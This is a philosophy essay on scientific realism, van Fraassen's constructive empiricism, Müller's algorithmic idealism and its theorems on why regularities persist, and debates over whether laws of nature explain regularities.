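Realists think that van Fraassen leaves the success of science unexplained. In 1975 Hilary Putnam wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Engineers build lasers and transistors by relying on what physicists say about electrons. It would be an astonishing coincidence for these devices to work if nothing much like electrons existed, but it is unsurprising if the theory is at least roughly true.

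Van Fraassen answers with an analogy to evolution. We can explain why a mouse runs from a cat without supposing that it understands the cat's intentions, since mice that didn't run have left no descendants. Likewise, scientists drop theories that fail, so the ones they still hold are bound to be successful. This explains why our present theories have a good record, but it doesn't explain why any one of them succeeds. Peter Lipton compared it to a club that admits only people with red hair. The rule explains why all the members have red hair, but not why Arthur, a member, has it. Selection also gives no reason to expect a theory that has passed earlier tests to pass new ones, and successful new predictions impress realists most.

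Bayes' rule shows a weakness in the realist's argument. Suppose that true theories always succeed and that false ones succeed one time in twenty. Success then multiplies the odds that a theory is true by 20. But if only one in a hundred of the theories that scientists might propose is true, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 20 to 99, so a successful theory still has only about a 17 per cent chance of being true. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender argued in 2004 that the realist's argument ignores this starting proportion, and that nobody knows what it is. History gives some reason not to assume that it is high. In the early nineteenth century Laplace corrected Newton's figure for the speed of sound, which was about 15 per cent too low, by allowing for the heat that air gives off when it is compressed, although he wrongly thought of heat as a weightless fluid.

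A theory's success also can't favour its truth over its empirical adequacy, because a theory that is right about everything observable succeeds exactly as often as one that is right about everything. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is therefore 1. Adequacy is also at least as probable as truth, since every true theory is empirically adequate.

A realist can answer that we still need to explain why all observable things behave just as they would if there were electrons. The obvious explanation is that there are electrons. But believing in them for that reason means inferring a hypothesis from its power to explain, and van Fraassen doubts that such inferences can justify beliefs about things we cannot observe. The philosopher Arthur Fine pressed this point in the 1980s, arguing that someone who doubts the method when physicists use it to establish that there are electrons has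 no reason to trust it when philosophers use it to establish that physicists are right.

Realists reply that we all rely on inference to the best explanation every day. Van Fraassen's example is a person who hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet at midnight, finds that her cheese has disappeared, and infers that she has a mouse. He answers that she may be following the rule of believing that the best explanation is true, or only the rule of believing that it is empirically adequate, and that her behaviour fits both equally well. A mouse is observable, so the two rules lead her to the same belief. They lead to different beliefs only about unobservable things like electrons, so her habits with mice don't show which rule she is following. This is a fair answer to the claim that everyone is already committed to realism, but it doesn't show that the narrower rule is better.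 For that, van Fraassen needs the difference between observable and unobservable things to matter.

### Where the observable ends

In 1962, the philosopher Grover Maxwell attacked the line between the observable and the unobservable. He described a series that runs from looking through a vacuum to looking through air, a window, spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope and a powerful one. He found no point in it where seeing stops and inferring starts. Van Fraassen replied that a vague word like "observable" can still be useful if it has clear cases on both sides. For example, "bald" is useful even though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald.

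His own standard is what a human being could see unaided, given the chance. The moons of Jupiter count as observable even though we discovered them through a telescope, because astronauts who flew close enough would see them. An electron does not count, even when it leaves a trail of droplets in a cloud chamber. The trail resembles the vapour behind a high-flying jet, but we could see the jet if we got close enough, and we could not see the electron at any distance.

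This standard permits belief in most of the explanation of the sunrise. An astronaut can watch the earth turn and see the edge of the daylight move across it, so a constructive empiricist can believe that the sun rises because the earth turns. She must withhold belief from the astronomer's explanation of why the sun shines, since no one could see hydrogen nuclei join in its core. She can still believe that the sun will swell up in several billion years, because anyone there could see it.

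Ian Hacking produced the best-known evidence that van Fraassen draws the line between the observable and the unobservable in the wrong place. Biologists sometimes mount microscope specimens on tiny metal grids with a letter in each square. Manufacturers draw the grid by hand, large enough to see, then shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. Seen through a microscope, the tiny grid has the same letters in the same places as the drawing. Hacking thought it would be mad to doubt that the tiny grid is really lettered, since we made it that way and several kinds of microscope, which work on different physical principles, all show the letters. Van Fraassen can reply that we need only believe that microscopes produce such images whenever people use them in this way. But then we would have to accept a remarkable agreement between a drawing we can see and a pattern we allegedly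 cannot, without looking for an explanation.

Paul Churchland raised a different worry by imagining beings like us except that each was born with an electron microscope in place of one eye. They could see viruses unaided, so by van Fraassen's standard they could believe in viruses while we, with the same images on our screens, could not. Van Fraassen accepted this. He held that what counts as observable depends on the community of inquirers, and would change if such beings joined ours. His standard concerns what we should believe, not what exists, and what we should believe can depend on facts about us. Still, his line follows the limits of human eyesight, which seem a poor guide to where our evidence ends.

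### Truth as successful prediction

Van Fraassen does not change the idea of truth, so a theory of electrons is true only if there are electrons. Gordon Seidoh Worley proposes changing it in his LessWrong essay *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion* (2022). If beliefs are maps and a true belief is one that matches the territory, he argues, then we must assume that there is a territory before we have any standard for judging whether that assumption is true. In practice, he says, we only ever compare predictions with experiences, so he suggests that a belief is true to the extent that it predicts what we experience. The map then consists of predictions and the territory consists of experience. Worley grants that people may come to infer an external world from their experience, but he objects to assuming one at the start.

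Readers of the essay raised several objections, one of which involved a stopped clock that always shows ten and whose owner happens to check it at ten. He predicts the time correctly from a faulty picture of the world, and if truth is only success in prediction, it is hard to say what is wrong with his picture. One can answer that the clock will mislead him at eleven, but it is stopped even if he never looks at it again.

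Another reader imagined two people too far apart ever to meet. One has the characters "Hlo elt!" and the other has "el,raiy". Taken alternately, the characters spell "Hello, reality!". It seems to be a fact that the two strings fit together this way, although neither person will ever have an experience that depends on it.

The longest exchange was about a universe that runs on the Game of Life, in which each square of a large grid is on or off and simple rules determine each pattern from the one before. Such a universe could contain thinking beings. One of them might say that there is a complete list of which squares are on at each moment, and that she knows almost none of it but is 99.99 per cent sure it obeys four rules. Her companion tells her that if she can't recite the list, there isn't one. The reader who invented the conversation thought she was plainly right. Worley replied that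 she has inferred the list from inside her universe, so she should be careful about basing her reasoning on it. That is a reason for her to be less than certain of the list, but not to think that there is no list or that "there is a list" means only that she will have certain experiences. When the reader suggested that she could treat the list as a hypothesis and grow more confident as its predictions came true, Worley agreed, and said that a person can't grow more confident in this way of something she has simply assumed.

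The disagreement is narrower than the essay's title suggests. If the existence of a territory is a hypothesis that we may revise, as one critic pointed out, then people may begin by assuming it. Worley is right that nobody can compare a belief with the world without using other experiences. That is a fact about how we check beliefs, and it leaves open what makes them true. Another critic noticed that if we treat it as a theory of truth and say that a belief is true because it predicts well, we give up on explaining why it predicts well. We would normally say that our predictions about dawn succeed because the earth turns.

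### A law for the next experience

In *Law without law* (2019), the physicist Markus Müller offers an explanation of why our predictions succeed that doesn't assume an external world. He begins with the momentary state of an observer, which includes everything she currently perceives and remembers, consciously or not. He represents each state as a finite string of 0s and 1s. At each step the string grows by one digit, as she learns the answer to one more yes-or-no question. He also doesn't assume that observers have bodies, or that they are human or conscious, and most of the strings don't correspond to anything we would recognise.

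Müller's postulate sets the chances of the next digit equal to the probabilities that Solomonoff's method of prediction would give someone who knew the whole string so far. Solomonoff had proposed a rule for belief, and Müller turns it into a law of nature. In his example, an insect crawling towards the edge of a table has a high chance of soon being in a state of falling, although it may be too simple to have any beliefs about this. The chance depends only on the information in the insect's state, which may include nerve signals about the edge.

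Müller's *Algorithmic idealism* (2025) gives the view its present name and states it without tying it to strings of digits. On this view, a person is a pattern that has no location. Copies of the pattern may occur in many places in many possible worlds, but Müller thinks it is as much a mistake to ask which copy a person is as to ask whether the number five is the fingers of the left hand or the right. It does make sense to ask what she will probably experience next, and the postulate is meant to answer that question because physics sometimes can't. If a company scans a dying patient's brain and simulates it, the patient can't learn from a complete physical description of the hospital and the computer whether to expect to wake up in the simulation.

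### Why regularities persist

If no world keeps the sun rising, something else has to account for the regularity of the observer's experience. Müller proves that regularities tend to last anyway. He represents the observer's state as a string of binary digits, and a regularity means that the answer to some yes-or-no question about that state stays "yes". A program must be able to answer the question in finite time. The question must also be sustainable, which means that the empty string gets a "yes", and that any string that gets a "yes" can be extended by at least one of the two possible next digits to give another "yes". This ensures that the regularity can always continue.

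One of his examples is the question whether at least 90 per cent of a string's digits are 1s. For strings shorter than ten digits, he counts the answer as "yes" if adding digits could produce a ten-digit string that meets the threshold. So 110 passes, because seven more 1s would make nine out of ten, and 1100 fails. The question is sustainable because adding a 1 never lowers the proportion of 1s. If nine of the first ten digits are 1s, another 1 raises the proportion to ten out of eleven, or about 91 per cent, while a 0 lowers it to nine out of eleven, or about 82 per cent, and breaks the regularity.

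The theorem, which has a short proof, is that if the answer has been "yes" at every step so far, the chance of a "no" at the next step falls towards zero as the record grows.

1. Because the question is sustainable, a program can generate an endless string that gets a "yes" at every stage. It adds a digit that keeps the answer at "yes", then another, and so on. For the 90 per cent question, a program that prints 1 for ever will do.
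2. Say that this program is *K* binary digits long. Solomonoff's method then gives every initial stretch of the endless string a probability of at least 2^(−*K*), however long the stretch.
3. An observer whose digits follow that string gets a "yes" every time. So the chance of getting a "yes" at all of the first *n* steps is at least 2^(−*K*), whatever *n* is.
4. Call the chance of a "no" at each step, given that every earlier answer was "yes", *q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃ and so on. The chance of *n* straight "yes" answers is then (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)...(1 − *q*ₙ).
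5. If the *q*s added up to more and more without limit, this product would shrink to zero, which step 3 rules out. So they have a finite total, and that is possible only if they fall towards zero.

The chances of a break, added up over the whole endless future, total at most *K* ln 2, or about 0.69*K*, where *K* is the number of digits in the shortest program that keeps the regularity going. The total is less than 14 if a 20-digit program is enough, and at most about 693 if the shortest program has 1,000 digits. Müller treats this total as a measure of the exceptions to a rule, so simpler regularities should tend to have fewer. The theorem also covers a question whose answer switches at some step *N*, as "grue" does, but a program for the switching regularity usually has to contain the number *N*. Müller expects the plain regularity to settle down much sooner, and the switching one to become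 reliable only long after step *N*, and only for an observer who has seen the switch.

Under Laplace's rule, the chances of failure at successive sunrises are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so the rule assigns zero credence to the claim that the sun will always rise. In Müller's theory, the chance that a sustainable regularity never breaks is at least 2^(−*K*) from the start. But this is the chance that the regularity lasts, whereas the man who counts sunrises was asking how confident to be.

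### Settling into a law

Much of physics is about probabilities. Suppose a physicist measures an electron's spin along one axis, then along a second axis at right angles to the first, then along the first again, and so on. Each result is up or down with equal chances, so a record of *n* results looks like *n* tosses of a fair coin, and usually no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. The law behind it, that each result has a chance of one half, takes a very short program. Müller's second theorem is about laws of this kind, where a program can compute the probabilities and the events themselves may be irregular. It says that for any such law μ,

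the chance that the observer's own probabilities converge to those of μ is at least 2^(−*K*(μ)),

where *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ.

The proof combines two facts about Solomonoff's method. If the digits come from μ, the method's predictions converge to μ's probabilities with probability 1. The method also gives any set of sequences at least 2^(−*K*(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. Müller postulates that the method's probabilities are the real chances, so the chance of convergence is at least 2^(−*K*(μ)). That is at least 1 in 1,024 for a law with a 10-digit program, and at least about one in a million for a law with a 20-digit program.

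Once an observer's chances have settled down in this way, she can predict her experiences by imagining a process that produces them according to μ. Müller thinks that this imagined process is what we call the external world. It would start in a simple state, because its program is short, and become more complicated as it runs, which he compares to the Big Bang. A person who runs away when she sees something striped approaching is using her picture of the process to predict her future states. He calls such computations extremely convenient fictions, and doesn't suppose that a computer is running the process somewhere.

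Müller needs a separate argument for other people's experiences. In his theory, if you are almost certain to see your friend watch the sun rise tomorrow, it doesn't automatically follow that your friend is almost certain to see it. Your friend's chances depend only on your friend's own state, while the chances of what you will see your friend do come from your world. He proves that these two sets of chances converge as your friend's state takes in more information, and that they roughly agree once that state contains much more information than a description of the law that governs your friend in your world. Where they disagree, you would be watching someone whose experiences are mostly not the ones you see them having. He first called these cases "probabilistic zombies", and later "changelings".

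### What the theorems leave open

The theorems are sound, but they guarantee less about the next step than they seem to. A total below 14 means that no more than about 1,400 steps can carry a 1 per cent risk of a break, but the theorem doesn't identify those steps. After a run of *n* 1s, the chance that the next digit is a 0 is about 2^(−*K*(*n*)), where *K*(*n*) is now the length of the shortest program that prints the number *n*. For most numbers this is roughly 1/*n*. But a number like ten to the power of a million has a very short description, so when the run reaches that length, the chance of a 0 is far higher than at neighbouring lengths. Müller notes that these points are so rare that an observer would typically never notice them.

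The choice of programming language is a bigger problem, because a suitable language can give the next digit almost any chance between 0 and 1. Müller therefore counts as predictions of the theory only the results that are the same for every universal language, and these are mostly about the long run. He imagines a physicist trained on Newton who complains that quantum theory gives only probabilities, and a quantum physicist who then complains that Müller's theory doesn't even give definite ones. He replies to both that nature may contain less structure than we expected. He may be right, but then there is no fact about how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow for the man who has seen 10,000 sunrises, only about what happens to his chances eventually.

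The second theorem sets a minimum chance for each law, which is higher for simpler laws. It doesn't show that the observer's chances are certain to settle down to some computable law, and Müller says he doesn't know whether they are. He suspects that some weaker form of the result always holds, and he assumes convergence for the rest of his argument. The program for μ must specify the observer's place in the world as well as the world's laws, so the guaranteed minimum may be tiny for someone like us, even in a world with simple laws.

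Both theorems belong to what Müller calls the bit model, in which a state only ever gets longer, so an observer never forgets anything. Müller regards this as unrealistic and has been working on a version that allows forgetting. In *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), which he revised in August 2026 to make more modest claims, Krzysztof Sienicki also insists that the theorems apply only to one preliminary way of making the general view's two postulates precise. He thinks the view would fail in its main aims if it couldn't reproduce the statistics of quantum experiments, or if no version with forgetting gave similar theorems.

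Even a perfect version would rest on the postulate that the chances follow a universal method of induction. If the postulate is true, it is a fact about the territory, and it explains why an observer's regularities last, whether or not she believes it. But Müller has no explanation for the postulate itself. He took his title from the physicist John Wheeler, who hoped to do without laws that hold for ever, yet the postulate is a law that holds at every step of every observer's experience. The proofs depend on this, because in step 4 the chances at every later step come from the same rule. Someone with Hume's doubts could ask why the rule should still apply tomorrow, and the theorems could not be used to answer, since they assume that it will.

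Müller's evidence for the postulate is that we find ourselves in what looks like a world with simple, probabilistic laws, as the theory leads us to expect. But he designed the theory to agree with ordinary physics in all ordinary situations. The likelihood ratio between his theory and the usual picture of a physical world is therefore close to 1 for observations in those situations, so they do little to favour either. The two disagree about cases like the patient who hopes to wake up in a simulation. Only the patient could learn the result, because the simulated person would claim to have woken up either way. Sienicki finds no contradiction in a theory whose distinctive predictions can be tested only in private, but he thinks private testing is a serious problem for a science that people do together.

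### A realist and an idealist

In July 2026 Müller published *Realism about the external world*, a debate with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes that the physical world is fundamental. McQueen and Müller (2026) call it an adversarial collaboration. They had agreed beforehand that it would succeed if McQueen admitted that new arguments could defend the theory against his objections, or if Müller admitted that the theory needed new ideas.

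McQueen's main objection was that Müller hadn't said what his probabilities are probabilities of. The postulate gives the probability that, if *you* are in one state now, *you* will be in another state next. If "you" refers to a self that jumps from state to state, then it makes sense to ask how many selves there are, which the theory is supposed to rule out, and some states may have no self in them. Suppose surgeons separate the two halves of a patient's brain and each half lives on in a different body. The theory gives the patient about an even chance of continuing as either one. If the patient's self jumps into one of them, the other has no self, and nobody could tell which one that is.

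The alternative is that a self is only a series of connected states, as Derek Parfit held. McQueen argued that Parfit could say this because Parfit believed in a physical world, where one state follows another in the same body. Müller's strings have no place or time. There are states of reading the next sentence of this page, reading the last one again, and throwing the page away, and the theory gives each of them some chance of coming next. Nothing in the strings makes one of these states the real continuation of the reader. Saying that a self follows the most probable path doesn't help, because then nothing improbable could ever happen to anyone.

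Müller replied that the theory contains only states and needs no selves. Physicists have used quantum probabilities for a century without agreeing on what they mean. He described Alice, who is duplicated repeatedly until 2ⁿ people remember being her. All of them are conscious, and no outside record could show which of them she "really" became. Alice can use the probabilities to decide what to expect, and someone who has a very improbable experience has not refuted them, just as a lottery winner has not refuted the odds.

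The comparison with quantum theory helps Müller less than he suggests. Physicists can repeat a quantum experiment thousands of times and compare the frequencies with the predictions, so they know how to use the probabilities even if they disagree about what they are. Nobody can do this with the chance that Alice becomes one particular copy. Müller conceded this and agreed that he has to develop the interpretation of his probabilities further.

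The other dispute was about Boltzmann brains. If the universe lasts long enough, random movements of matter should occasionally assemble a brain with false memories of an ordinary life. In some cosmological theories these brains vastly outnumber ordinary ones. It seems to follow that you are probably one of them and will shortly disintegrate, and that your reasons for believing the cosmological theory are worthless. Müller's theory implies that the number of such brains doesn't matter, because your state contains a long record of orderly experience and more orderly experience is likely to follow.

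McQueen answered that a state includes information its owner isn't aware of. The insect's state, for example, contains signs of the table's edge. A Boltzmann brain's state could likewise contain signs of the chaos around it, and disintegration would then be the predictable next step. You might be in such a state without knowing it. Müller replied that random surroundings have almost nothing in common with the brain that happens to form in them. The shortest program that produces the coming experiences from the brain's present state would therefore have to list them, which makes them very improbable. He granted that McQueen would be right if the state did contain such signs, but argued that in the vast majority of Boltzmann brains it does not.

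This reply depends on what most Boltzmann brains are like, which is odd in a theory in which their number is supposed to be irrelevant. It also leaves out the person who has to decide what to expect while knowing only part of her own state. The theory gives the chances for a complete state but no rule for someone with partial knowledge, and Müller accepted this as the second point that needs more work.

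McQueen and Müller considered the exchange a success by the standard they had set, and left readers to judge who was right. Neither point Müller conceded requires him to change his postulates. But both concern the step from a law about what will happen to an observer to what she is justified in expecting, and he had hoped that a theory starting from her experience would make that step easy.

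## What a law must be to explain a regularity

Müller explains why regularities last by a postulate that he cannot explain. People who believe in a physical world also have to leave something unexplained, but ordinary science lets them explain a great deal first. Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that the square of its orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the sun as the earth is. The cube of 5.2 is about 141, and the square root of 141 is about 11.9, so Jupiter should take about 11.9 years to orbit the sun, and it does.

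Newton's laws of motion and gravitation explain Kepler's rule. Most planets' orbits are nearly circular, and for a circle the argument is short. A planet of mass *m* that goes round a circle of radius *r* in a time *T* needs a force of 4π²*mr*/*T*² to keep it from flying off in a straight line. The sun, whose mass is *M*, pulls on it with a force of *GMm*/*r*², where *G* is the same constant everywhere. If we set the two equal, the planet's mass cancels and we get

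*T*² = (4π² / *GM*) × *r*³.

Nothing inside the brackets depends on the planet, so all the planets follow the same rule. Jupiter's moons follow a similar one, with Jupiter's mass in place of the sun's. Newton's laws also imply that Kepler's rules are only approximately true, because the planets pull slightly on one another.

Einstein gave a deeper explanation in 1915 with general relativity, in which matter curves space and time and the planets follow the straightest paths available. Where gravity is weak and things move much more slowly than light, his equation gives almost exactly Newton's formula. It also accounts for a slow turning of Mercury's orbit, about a hundredth of a degree per century, that Newton's theory could not explain.

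At each layer, physicists explained a regularity by citing a wider regularity and some particular facts, such as the mass of the sun, without needing a philosophical account of what a law is. The philosophical dispute concerns the regularities at the bottom layer. Chen (2023), in *Laws of Physics*, follows the physicist Steven Weinberg in holding that no deeper principle explains the fundamental laws. Nobody knows yet what these laws are, so philosophers often use Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, as a stand-in. As Hildebrand points out in *Non-Humean theories of natural necessity*, philosophers can agree about every equation in physics and still disagree about what makes an equation a law.

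### Laws as summaries

The American philosopher David Lewis thought that the world consists fundamentally of particular facts about what is where and when, such as the position of a particle or the strength of a field at a point. He called the whole history of these facts a mosaic. In his view, no fact in the mosaic forces any other to be as it is. Philosophers call such views Humean, although Hume wrote that the ultimate causes of things are hidden from us, which is different from saying that there are none.

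For Lewis, a law is a regularity that belongs to the best summary of the mosaic. Chen and Goldstein (2021), in *Governing Without A Fundamental Direction of Time*, illustrate this with a world of charged particles and an electromagnetic field. One true summary lists the state of every point at every moment, which is complete but extremely complicated. Another is "Things exist", which is simple but tells us almost nothing. A third contains Maxwell's equations and the law for the force on a charge. It is short and rules out nearly every way the particles and the field might have behaved. The third strikes the best balance between simplicity and information, so on Lewis's account its equations are the laws of that world.

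This account can separate laws from accidents. Presumably no sphere of gold anywhere is a mile across, and no sphere of uranium is either. The statement about uranium follows from nuclear physics, because a sphere that large would explode, and nuclear physics belongs in the best summary. The statement about gold would have to be included separately, and it would add too little information to be worth the extra length.

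An invented word could make a summary of the world both simple and informative. Suppose "F" names a property that everything in the actual world has and nothing in any other world would have. "Everything is F" is then very short and, in a sense, tells us everything. Lewis excluded such summaries by requiring the best one to mention only natural properties, such as mass and charge. He therefore needed the same distinction between natural and artificial properties that people need in order to prefer green to grue. When Chen compared versions of Maxwell's theory, he treated simplicity as evidence that something is a law, whereas for Lewis, to be a law is to belong to the summary that best balances simplicity and information.

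If *F* = *ma* is a basic law, Lewis can say that it is a law because all bodies at all times move in accordance with it and it summarises their motions very briefly. But he cannot say why they all move that way. Loewer (2019), in *Humean Laws and Explanation*, accepts this. He agrees that Kepler's rules would look like a coincidence if Newton's laws did not explain them, but holds that the most basic regularities have no further scientific explanation. Bhogal, in *Humeanism about Laws of Nature*, suggests why that might be acceptable. If we explain things by fitting them into more general patterns, the most general patterns must go unexplained because no wider pattern exists. Bhogal, himself a Humean, admits that philosophers have yet to work out this theory of explanation in detail. They separately dispute whether so much order with nothing to explain it would be an incredible coincidence.

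### Laws that govern

David Armstrong said that if you believe the regularities need no explanation, "you can believe anything". In the late 1970s and early 1980s he, Fred Dretske and Michael Tooley independently proposed explaining them by laws, which they took to be relations between universals. A universal is a property understood as a single thing present in everything that has it, so two bodies with a mass of 2 kilograms literally have something in common. Armstrong called the relation necessitation. On their view, having a mass of 2 kilograms and being under a total force of 6 newtons together necessitate having an acceleration of 3 metres per second per second. This one fact about the properties explains why every body with that mass under that force accelerates at that rate. They held that the relation might not have held, so the laws could have been different.

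In 2007 Tim Maudlin proposed that we accept laws as basic, as he thinks physicists do, and that laws produce each later state of the world from earlier ones. He also takes the direction of time to be basic. These claims let him explain the flagpole example, which caused trouble for Hempel. The pole and the sunlight, together with the laws, produce the shadow, but the shadow does not produce the pole.

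Chen and Goldstein also take laws to be basic facts but think that Maudlin asks too much in requiring them to produce later states from earlier ones. Gauss's law, one of Maxwell's equations, doesn't do this, since it relates the electric charges in a region to the field there at the same moment. Some physicists hold that it is a law that the universe began in a highly ordered state, which would help explain why heat flows from hot things to cold ones, but no earlier state could have produced that one. Einstein's equation allows universes with loops in time, where an event would help to produce itself.

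Chen and Goldstein therefore say that laws constrain. *F* = *ma* rules out every possible history in which some body breaks it, and the actual history has to be one of those that remain. They add that a constraint explains things only if it is simple. An endless list of permitted histories would not help us, whereas we learn something when we find that a short equation underlies complicated motions. A Humean can claim the same benefit from a short equation, and the two accounts differ only over whether anything made the world conform to it.

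Other philosophers think the necessity comes from the nature of things themselves. For Alexander Bird, charge is by its nature a disposition to attract and repel, so negative charges could not fail to attract positive ones. Bird's view explains the regularity by what charge is. But it also implies that the laws could not have been different, which most people find hard to believe.

### The circularity objection

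Humeans usually want to say that their laws explain things too. Maudlin objects that if the laws are as they are because of the mosaic, they cannot explain the mosaic. Lange (2023), in *A new circularity in explanations by Humean laws of nature*, sets out the objection using the example of flames that turn yellow when they contain sodium salt. The full objection runs as follows.

1. The instances help to explain the law. Each sodium flame that burns yellow helps to make it a law that all sodium flames burn yellow.
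2. The law helps to explain the instances. This flame burns yellow partly because it is a law that sodium flames do.
3. Explanation is transitive. If one thing helps to explain a second, and the second helps to explain a third, then the first helps to explain the third.
4. So the fact that this flame burns yellow helps to explain why it burns yellow.
5. But nothing helps to explain itself.

The critics conclude that the first premise, which comes from the best-system account, must be false. The circle between a galaxy's recession and its red shift was harmless because the recession explains the red shift, while the red shift is only evidence for the recession. Both halves of the Humean's circle are explanations, so she needs another defence.

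Loewer supplied one in 2012 by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. We explain a fact metaphysically by saying what it consists in. For example, a gas has a certain temperature because its molecules have a certain average energy of motion. We usually explain an event scientifically by citing something earlier that led to it. For example, a balloon burst because someone heated the air inside. The mosaic explains metaphysically why a regularity is a law, and the law helps to explain events scientifically. If the third premise holds only within one kind of explanation, the fourth step does not follow.

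Lange replied in 2013 that scientists often combine the two kinds of explanation. For example, faster molecules make up the rise in temperature, and the rise in temperature explains why the balloon burst, so the faster molecules explain it too. Loewer accepts this example because the heating caused the bursting, and whatever makes up a cause helps to produce its effect. But he thinks that applying the principle to laws assumes that laws act somewhat as causes do, which Humeans deny. Elizabeth Miller offered a counterexample, which Bhogal finds persuasive. The energy of one air molecule in a room is part of what makes up the room's temperature, and the temperature helps to explain how fast a drop of water runs down a cold glass, but that one molecule seems irrelevant to the drop's speed.

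Bhogal and Callum Duguid go further and say why the two explanations should not be combined into one. When we explain the yellow flame by the law, we fit it into a pattern with countless other flames, but when we explain why the pattern is a law, we break it up into separate flames, which does not unify anything.

Lange built his 2023 argument to get round all this by making both links metaphysical.

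1. The fact that this flame burns yellow helps to explain metaphysically why "All sodium flames burn yellow" is a law rather than an accidental truth. Each yellow flame gives the generalisation more to cover, and so a better claim to a place in the best summary.
2. The fact that the generalisation is a law rather than an accident explains metaphysically why it can explain this flame's colour.
3. So the fact that this flame burns yellow helps to explain why the law can explain it.

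The third line may look harmless because, whatever laws are, nothing can explain why the flame is yellow unless it is yellow. Lange answers that this requirement accounts for why the law explains the colour rather than there being no yellow flame to explain. His conclusion is about why, given a yellow flame and a true generalisation, the generalisation explains the colour rather than merely being true of it. Only someone with a Humean account of laws has to say that the flame itself helps make the generalisation explanatory.

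The flame no longer explains itself, but Lange thinks it is just as bad for a fact to help give something the power to explain that fact. Humeans can reply that this would be vicious only if a scientific explanation had to cite something the event depends on, and they deny that events depend on laws. Duguid writes that "Humean laws are not responsible for anything". He thinks we often explain things just by pointing to a pattern, as when a student says he sits at the back of the lecture theatre because all the cool kids do. Lange objects that the student may have the same reason as the others for sitting there, or may want to look cool. Either way, his remark suggests an explanation that has nothing to do with his being one instance of a pattern. Lange concludes that Humean laws don't explain events, but concedes that he has no conclusive argument.

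The lecture theatre example does favour Lange. But a Humean can still derive Kepler's rule from Newton's laws and show that planets, moons and cannonballs all follow one pattern. She gives up only the idea that the laws make Jupiter orbit the Sun every 11.9 years. To turn this into an objection, her critics must show that a proper explanation has to include something that makes Jupiter do so.

### Do scientists demand more than a pattern?

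Emery (2022), in *The Governing Conception of Laws*, looks for the missing argument in the history of physics. In the 1920s physicists found that energy seemed to go missing in beta decay, a kind of radioactive decay. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested, as what he called a desperate remedy, that an unseen particle, later named the neutrino, carried it off. Niels Bohr proposed instead that energy is conserved only on average. Experiments ruled this out in 1933, and physicists soon accepted the neutrino, more than twenty years before anybody detected one. In the late 1990s, when astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, they attributed it to "dark energy" while admitting that they hardly knew what it was.

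Emery concludes that scientists will not leave a well-established pattern unexplained, even if they have to introduce something very strange to explain it. They also don't think it is enough to cite a wider pattern. If they did, they could have simply said that the expansion of the universe is always speeding up. She argues that philosophers should follow the same rule. It would then follow that bodies obey *F* = *ma* because it is a law, and that we should accept such laws even if we have little idea what they are.

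The comparison with the neutrino is weaker than it looks. Physicists could go on to test for the neutrino, which they detected in 1956, but a governing law implies nothing about what we will observe beyond the regularity itself. Physicists don't treat hypotheses that add no testable predictions as they treated the neutrino. The leading candidate for dark energy, moreover, is a constant in Einstein's equation. With this constant, the equation that covers the orbit of Mercury also implies that the expansion of the universe speeds up once matter has thinned out enough. A Humean would describe that as fitting a surprising fact into a wider pattern, provided that the pattern covers much else.

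### From "it is a law" to "it happens"

If Emery is right that laws are more than patterns, we need to explain why "it is a law that *p*" should guarantee *p*. Lewis avoids this problem because he considers only true summaries, so whatever belongs to the best one is true. Armstrong has to explain why a relation between two universals should affect the particular things that have them. Van Fraassen called this the inference problem in *Laws and Symmetry*. Lewis complained that calling the relation "necessitation" does not give it the power to necessitate, "any more than one can have mighty biceps just by being called 'Armstrong'".

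The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer thinks the problem has an easy solution. Anyone who introduces something basic into a theory has to say how it behaves, so a defender of governing laws may simply adopt the axiom that every law is true. Similarly, we do not ask why a basic quantity in physics follows the rule it does. The axiom makes the inference from law to pattern valid. Hildebrand thinks any remaining worry is about whether we understand the basic notion of a law at all.

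But a hypothesis can guarantee what we observe and still explain it badly. Hildebrand imagines a poker game in which the dealer immediately deals himself the best possible hand. Someone suggests that a demon arranged the cards because she wants you to lose and doubts that the dealer would win with a lesser hand. If such a demon exists, the dealer was bound to get that hand, but her wanting this is at least as puzzling as his getting it. Hildebrand thinks that basic laws of Maudlin's kind face the same difficulty. Nothing in the idea of a basic law requires what it dictates to be orderly, so we have replaced the question of why there are regularities with the question of why the laws are of a kind that produces them.

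Armstrong's account does better here. If laws relate properties, then whatever the laws are, things with the same properties will behave alike, and some regularity is bound to result. But this assumption makes it difficult for the account to cover other kinds of laws. A law about the first moment of the universe is hard to express as a relation between properties that many things share, and philosophers have raised similar doubts about the conservation of energy.

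For Descartes and Newton, laws described how God moves matter. Loewer thinks the idea of governing laws is left over from this picture and makes little sense without it. Chen and Goldstein answer that no world could violate the truth that 2 + 3 = 5, even though nobody enforces it, and they suggest that physical laws limit the world in a similar way. The comparison shows that a constraint needs no lawgiver, but it doesn't explain how a law that might have been false can limit anything. Chen and Goldstein grant that some mystery remains.

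It is doubtful that laws involving chance guarantee the regularities they explain. Emery describes silver atoms that pass through a magnet, which deflects some up and the rest down. Only those that went up then pass through a second magnet, turned slightly relative to the first. If the angle is 20 degrees, quantum theory gives each atom a 97 per cent chance of going up again, so about 970 in every 1,000 do. The law seems to be the reason for that pattern, yet it allows all 1,000 to go down. Armstrong spoke of a probability of necessitation in such cases, and Chen and Goldstein ask what that could mean. Emery suspects that governing is a distinct relation, different from both causing something and constituting it.

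*Do laws explain regularities?* (2016), a short post on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's blog, raises a simpler doubt. Physics textbooks use laws to explain particular events, but they do not usually explain why opposite charges attract, and they certainly don't say that charges attract because it is a law that they do. Someone who asks why opposite charges attract and is told that it is a law may reasonably think she has learned only that there is no deeper explanation.

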